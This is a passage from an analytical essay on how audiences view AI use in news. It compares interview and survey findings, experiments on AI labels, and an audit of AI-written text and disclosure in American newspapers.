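In his summary for the Reuters Institute, Newman lists greater comfort with AI transcription and translation among the report's key findings but doesn't mention that this finding comes from the interviews. Ross Arguedas is clearer about the source in her chapter, and in the Reuters Institute podcast episode *How audiences think about AI and journalism* (2024), she attributes the whole pattern of acceptable and unacceptable uses to the qualitative research.

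The ranking of text, illustrations, photographs and video also comes from the interviews, as do the views on disclosure and the finding that people reject complete automation. Survey respondents could not accept or reject fully automated news because both options included some human involvement.

Interviews with 45 people are good for discovering what people think but poor for counting how many think it. If 5% of a population holds some view, the chance that at least one of *n* randomly chosen people holds it is

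1 − 0.95ⁿ

Among the 45 people, the figure is 90%. But a percentage based on 45 randomly chosen people would have a margin of error of up to 15 points, and one based on the 15 people in a single country would have a margin of up to 25 points. Collao found Americans more open than others to AI-made content, but 15 people per country are far too few to establish that.

Craft did not choose people at random, either. A third of the participants were early adopters who used generative AI at least a few times a week. Nobody was over 55, and Craft excluded people who had never used AI and could not give an opinion about it. Collao thinks the group was very likely better informed and more positive about AI than the public.

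Spending a week trying out AI may also have changed people's minds in a way that ordinary life does not. Collao calls the change a research effect, but also a rough simulation of what might happen as people come across more AI in the news. The surveys have not shown such a change so far.

The Reuters Institute's 2025 survey of six countries allows a partial test of the order of acceptance. It covered 12 tasks done mostly by AI with some human oversight. The table matches each task to the closest of Craft's categories.

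| Task | Category in the interviews | Comfortable |
|---|---|---|
| Correcting spelling and grammar | Behind the scenes | 55% |
| Translation | Behind the scenes | 53% |
| Charts and infographics | New content | 47% |
| Data analysis | Behind the scenes | 45% |
| Writing a headline | New content | 41% |
| Turning text into audio or video, or the reverse | Delivery | 39% |
| Researching a story | Behind the scenes | 38% |
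| Generic illustration | New content | 35% |
| Writing an article's text | New content | 33% |
| Rewriting an article for different people | Delivery | 30% |
| Realistic image when no photograph exists | New content | 26% |
| Artificial presenter or author | Delivery | 19% |

Comfort averaged 48% for the behind-the-scenes tasks, 36% for new content and 29% for delivery. The survey agrees with the interviews on behind-the-scenes work but not on the order of the other two categories. Translation could also count as delivery, because Craft asked about translating both interviews and finished articles, but moving it would raise the delivery average only to 35%.

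Survey respondents were less comfortable with AI making realistic images, as the interviews would suggest, but text was not what they were most comfortable with. They were more comfortable with AI making charts than writing articles, and about equally comfortable with generic illustrations. The survey's 12 tasks did not include transcribing interviews, so the evidence that people are comfortable with that still comes from the 45 interviews.

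### What interviewees wanted from labels

At first, most interviewees wanted publishers to disclose every use of AI. After considering particular uses, many thought labels were unnecessary for routine behind-the-scenes work but essential for content made mostly by AI.

Participants expected AI labels to put them off. A 40-year-old British man said that if he learned AI had produced an item, he would "just not read that". Others said a blunt label would make them trust an item less, even though they would give the publisher credit for honesty. A label also would not make them accept a use of AI they already opposed.

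Collao advises publishers to explain what AI did and, where accurate, to write "with the help of" AI rather than "by AI". His study did not test how people react to different wordings, so this advice is based only on what participants said about labels.

### What labels do in experiments

The Reuters Institute chapter on AI cites early experimental research in which audiences found news labelled as AI-generated less trustworthy than news made by people. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (Prajod, Cools and colleagues, 2026) describes one experiment with this result, in which readers trusted AI-labelled articles less even though they judged them accurate and fair. The effect was weaker when the publisher also listed the article's sources.

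*AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, 2025) reports the largest of the newer experiments, which used a random sample of 3,861 British adults. In mid-2024, the researchers showed them an article about universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone whether or not they work, on a page that looked like a BBC News report. For about half the participants, chosen at random, the page ended with an "AI" icon and a sentence stating that ChatGPT had generated the report.

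The label lowered perceived accuracy by 0.16 points on a five-point scale. The average would fall by about that much if one reader in six rated the article a point lower and nobody else reacted. Interest in learning more about the policy fell by 0.10 points on a four-point scale. The label had no measurable effect on support for the policy or on concern about misinformation in online news.

Half the participants first read a short explanation of generative AI. The label's effect on perceived accuracy was 0.16 points smaller in this group, which implies a fall of roughly 0.08 points with the explanation and 0.24 without it. Wang and colleagues had predicted the opposite and found no such difference in the other three outcomes, so the result needs repeating. If the result holds, some of the distrust comes from unfamiliarity, and labels may matter less now than in 2024.

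Prajod and colleagues tested whether more detailed labels work better. They recruited 40 people around a research campus and analysed the results of 34. Everyone first read four unlabelled articles. In two further sessions, 16 people saw a one-line label on each article and 18 saw a detailed one. The detailed label described what the AI had done, confirmed that a person had reviewed the article and gave an address for reporting errors.

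| | No label | One line | Detailed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in political articles (out of 15) | 10.6 | 10.7 | 10.7 |
| Trust in lifestyle articles (out of 15) | 9.9 | 10.2 | 9.2 |
| Would subscribe to the outlet | 50% | 44% | 28% |

The lower trust in lifestyle articles with detailed labels was statistically significant. The overall fall in subscriptions narrowly missed significance, but the fall was significant for articles written largely by AI, where 4 of the 18 people would have subscribed. *Designed by Journalists, but Is It for Readers?* (Prajod, 2026) concludes from the same experiment that detailed labels reduce trust, but the political articles show no such effect. Because everyone read the unlabelled articles first, tiredness or growing familiarity with the task could also explain some of the differences between labelled and unlabelled articles.

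Even so, 22 of the 34 participants preferred the detailed label, while 11 preferred the single line. Several suggested compromising with a short notice that readers could click for more information. The people who asked for more detail may not have realised that it could lower their trust, so asking readers which label they prefer is a poor way to predict a label's effect.

### What people take "AI-generated" to mean

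Readers often seem to take "AI-generated" to mean that no person was involved. Prajod and colleagues report that Altay and Gilardi found people rated headlines with this label as less accurate and were less willing to share them. The label had this effect whether the headlines were true or false, and whether a person or AI had written them. Altay and Gilardi attributed the effect to people assuming that AI had produced the item entirely, without human supervision. Craft's participants made the same assumption when they first thought about AI in news.

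The 2024 survey asked about news made "mostly by artificial intelligence" and then mentioned human oversight. Some respondents may have overlooked or disbelieved the mention of oversight and answered as if the question were about full automation. If so, their answers would be weak evidence of how they would feel about an AI draft that an editor had carefully checked.

In the 2025 six-country survey, which offered both options, people answered differently about news made entirely by AI and news made mostly by AI with some human oversight. The 2024 survey had no fully automated option, so its respondents had less reason to notice the difference.

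### How much published news is AI-written

In the summer of 2025, about one in eleven articles on American newspaper websites appeared to contain AI-written text. Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025), in *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, ran 186,507 articles from 1,528 newspapers through the AI-text detector Pangram, which classified 5.2% as AI-generated and 3.9% as a mixture of human and AI writing.

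Pangram's makers are among the paper's co-authors and have a commercial interest in its reputation. But a check on older articles suggests that false alarms are rare. Pangram flagged only 5 of 5,029 opinion pieces published before December 2022, when hardly anyone could have used ChatGPT to write them. If it wrongly flagged articles at the same rate in 2025, only about 185 of the 17,059 it flagged that year would be mistakes. The older pieces came from three national newspapers, so the error rate for small local papers could differ.

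AI use was much more common at small newspapers. Pangram flagged 9.3% of articles at papers with a circulation below 100,000, compared with 1.7% at larger ones. Weather had the highest rate of any topic, at 28%, while crime was at 5% and war at 4%. These differences between topics roughly match the interviewees' preference for using AI on routine facts.

Opinion articles do not fit that preference. At the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and the *Wall Street Journal*, Pangram flagged 4.6% of opinion articles that summer, compared with 0.7% of other articles. Most of the flagged opinion pieces mixed human and AI text, and Pangram cannot show whether AI wrote the arguments or only polished the sentences.

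The audit also gives some support to interviewees' fears about errors. Russell and colleagues checked 100 articles that Pangram had classified as AI-generated and 100 it classified as human-written. They found at least one invented or false claim in 41 of the AI articles and 5 of the human ones. Smaller papers used more AI and probably have fewer editors, so weaker checking may explain part of the difference.

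Of 200 flagged articles, each from a different newspaper, only 7 disclosed the use of AI. Of the 200 newspapers, 12 had a public policy allowing AI and 2 had a policy forbidding it. The researchers found no public policy for the other 186.

### How often people notice labels

In a 2025 survey of six countries, 19% of respondents said they saw AI labels on news every day and another 9% said they saw them weekly, although 77% used news daily. The share who said they saw labels daily ranged from 6% in the UK to 33% in Japan, and was 16% in the US.

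The American figure looks high compared with the newspaper audit. If 9.1% of articles contain AI text and 3.5% of those disclose it, about one article in 300 carries a label. Someone who reads ten articles on a given day would have about a 3% chance of seeing one. People may see more labels on social media or television, or may misremember. The audit could also undercount labels, because it covered one article per newspaper and some newspaper groups routinely label items such as weather reports.

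People can also overlook labels. In the experiment by Prajod and colleagues, 6 of the 40 participants did not notice or read the label in at least one session, even though it was at the top of the article and the researchers had told them to read it.

### Why stated comfort may not predict what people read

People who dislike AI-written news can avoid it only if they recognise it. Just 7 of the 200 articles in the audit were labelled, so the British interviewee who would skip labelled items could have skipped only those. He would probably have had to guess about the rest, since readers can barely tell AI-written text from human writing.

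Survey respondents had only a description of AI products to judge, and people may judge a description more harshly than the product itself. Craft's participants rejected the idea of "an automatically generated news service", but they liked The Newsroom, an app that Craft had described to them that way. The app listed its sources, separated fact from opinion and drew little attention to its use of AI. A person also checked every story, which participants had not realised. People also disliked the idea of an AI newsreader but warmed to Radio Fórmula's Nat and her fellow presenters after seeing them, provided that a person had produced the stories.

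Interest in a subject can matter more than comfort with how an article was made. Prajod and colleagues let participants spend tokens to see the source behind an article, expecting this to reveal distrust. More people gave interest or curiosity as a reason (22) than trust (19). Trust mattered more when participants decided whether to subscribe, and 20 gave a lack of trust as a reason for refusing. Discomfort with AI may therefore affect subscriptions more than reading.

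But the subscriptions were imaginary, and none of these studies recorded what people read in everyday life. A publisher could test how labels affect reading by randomly showing different labels on the same AI-assisted articles and comparing how many visitors finish them.
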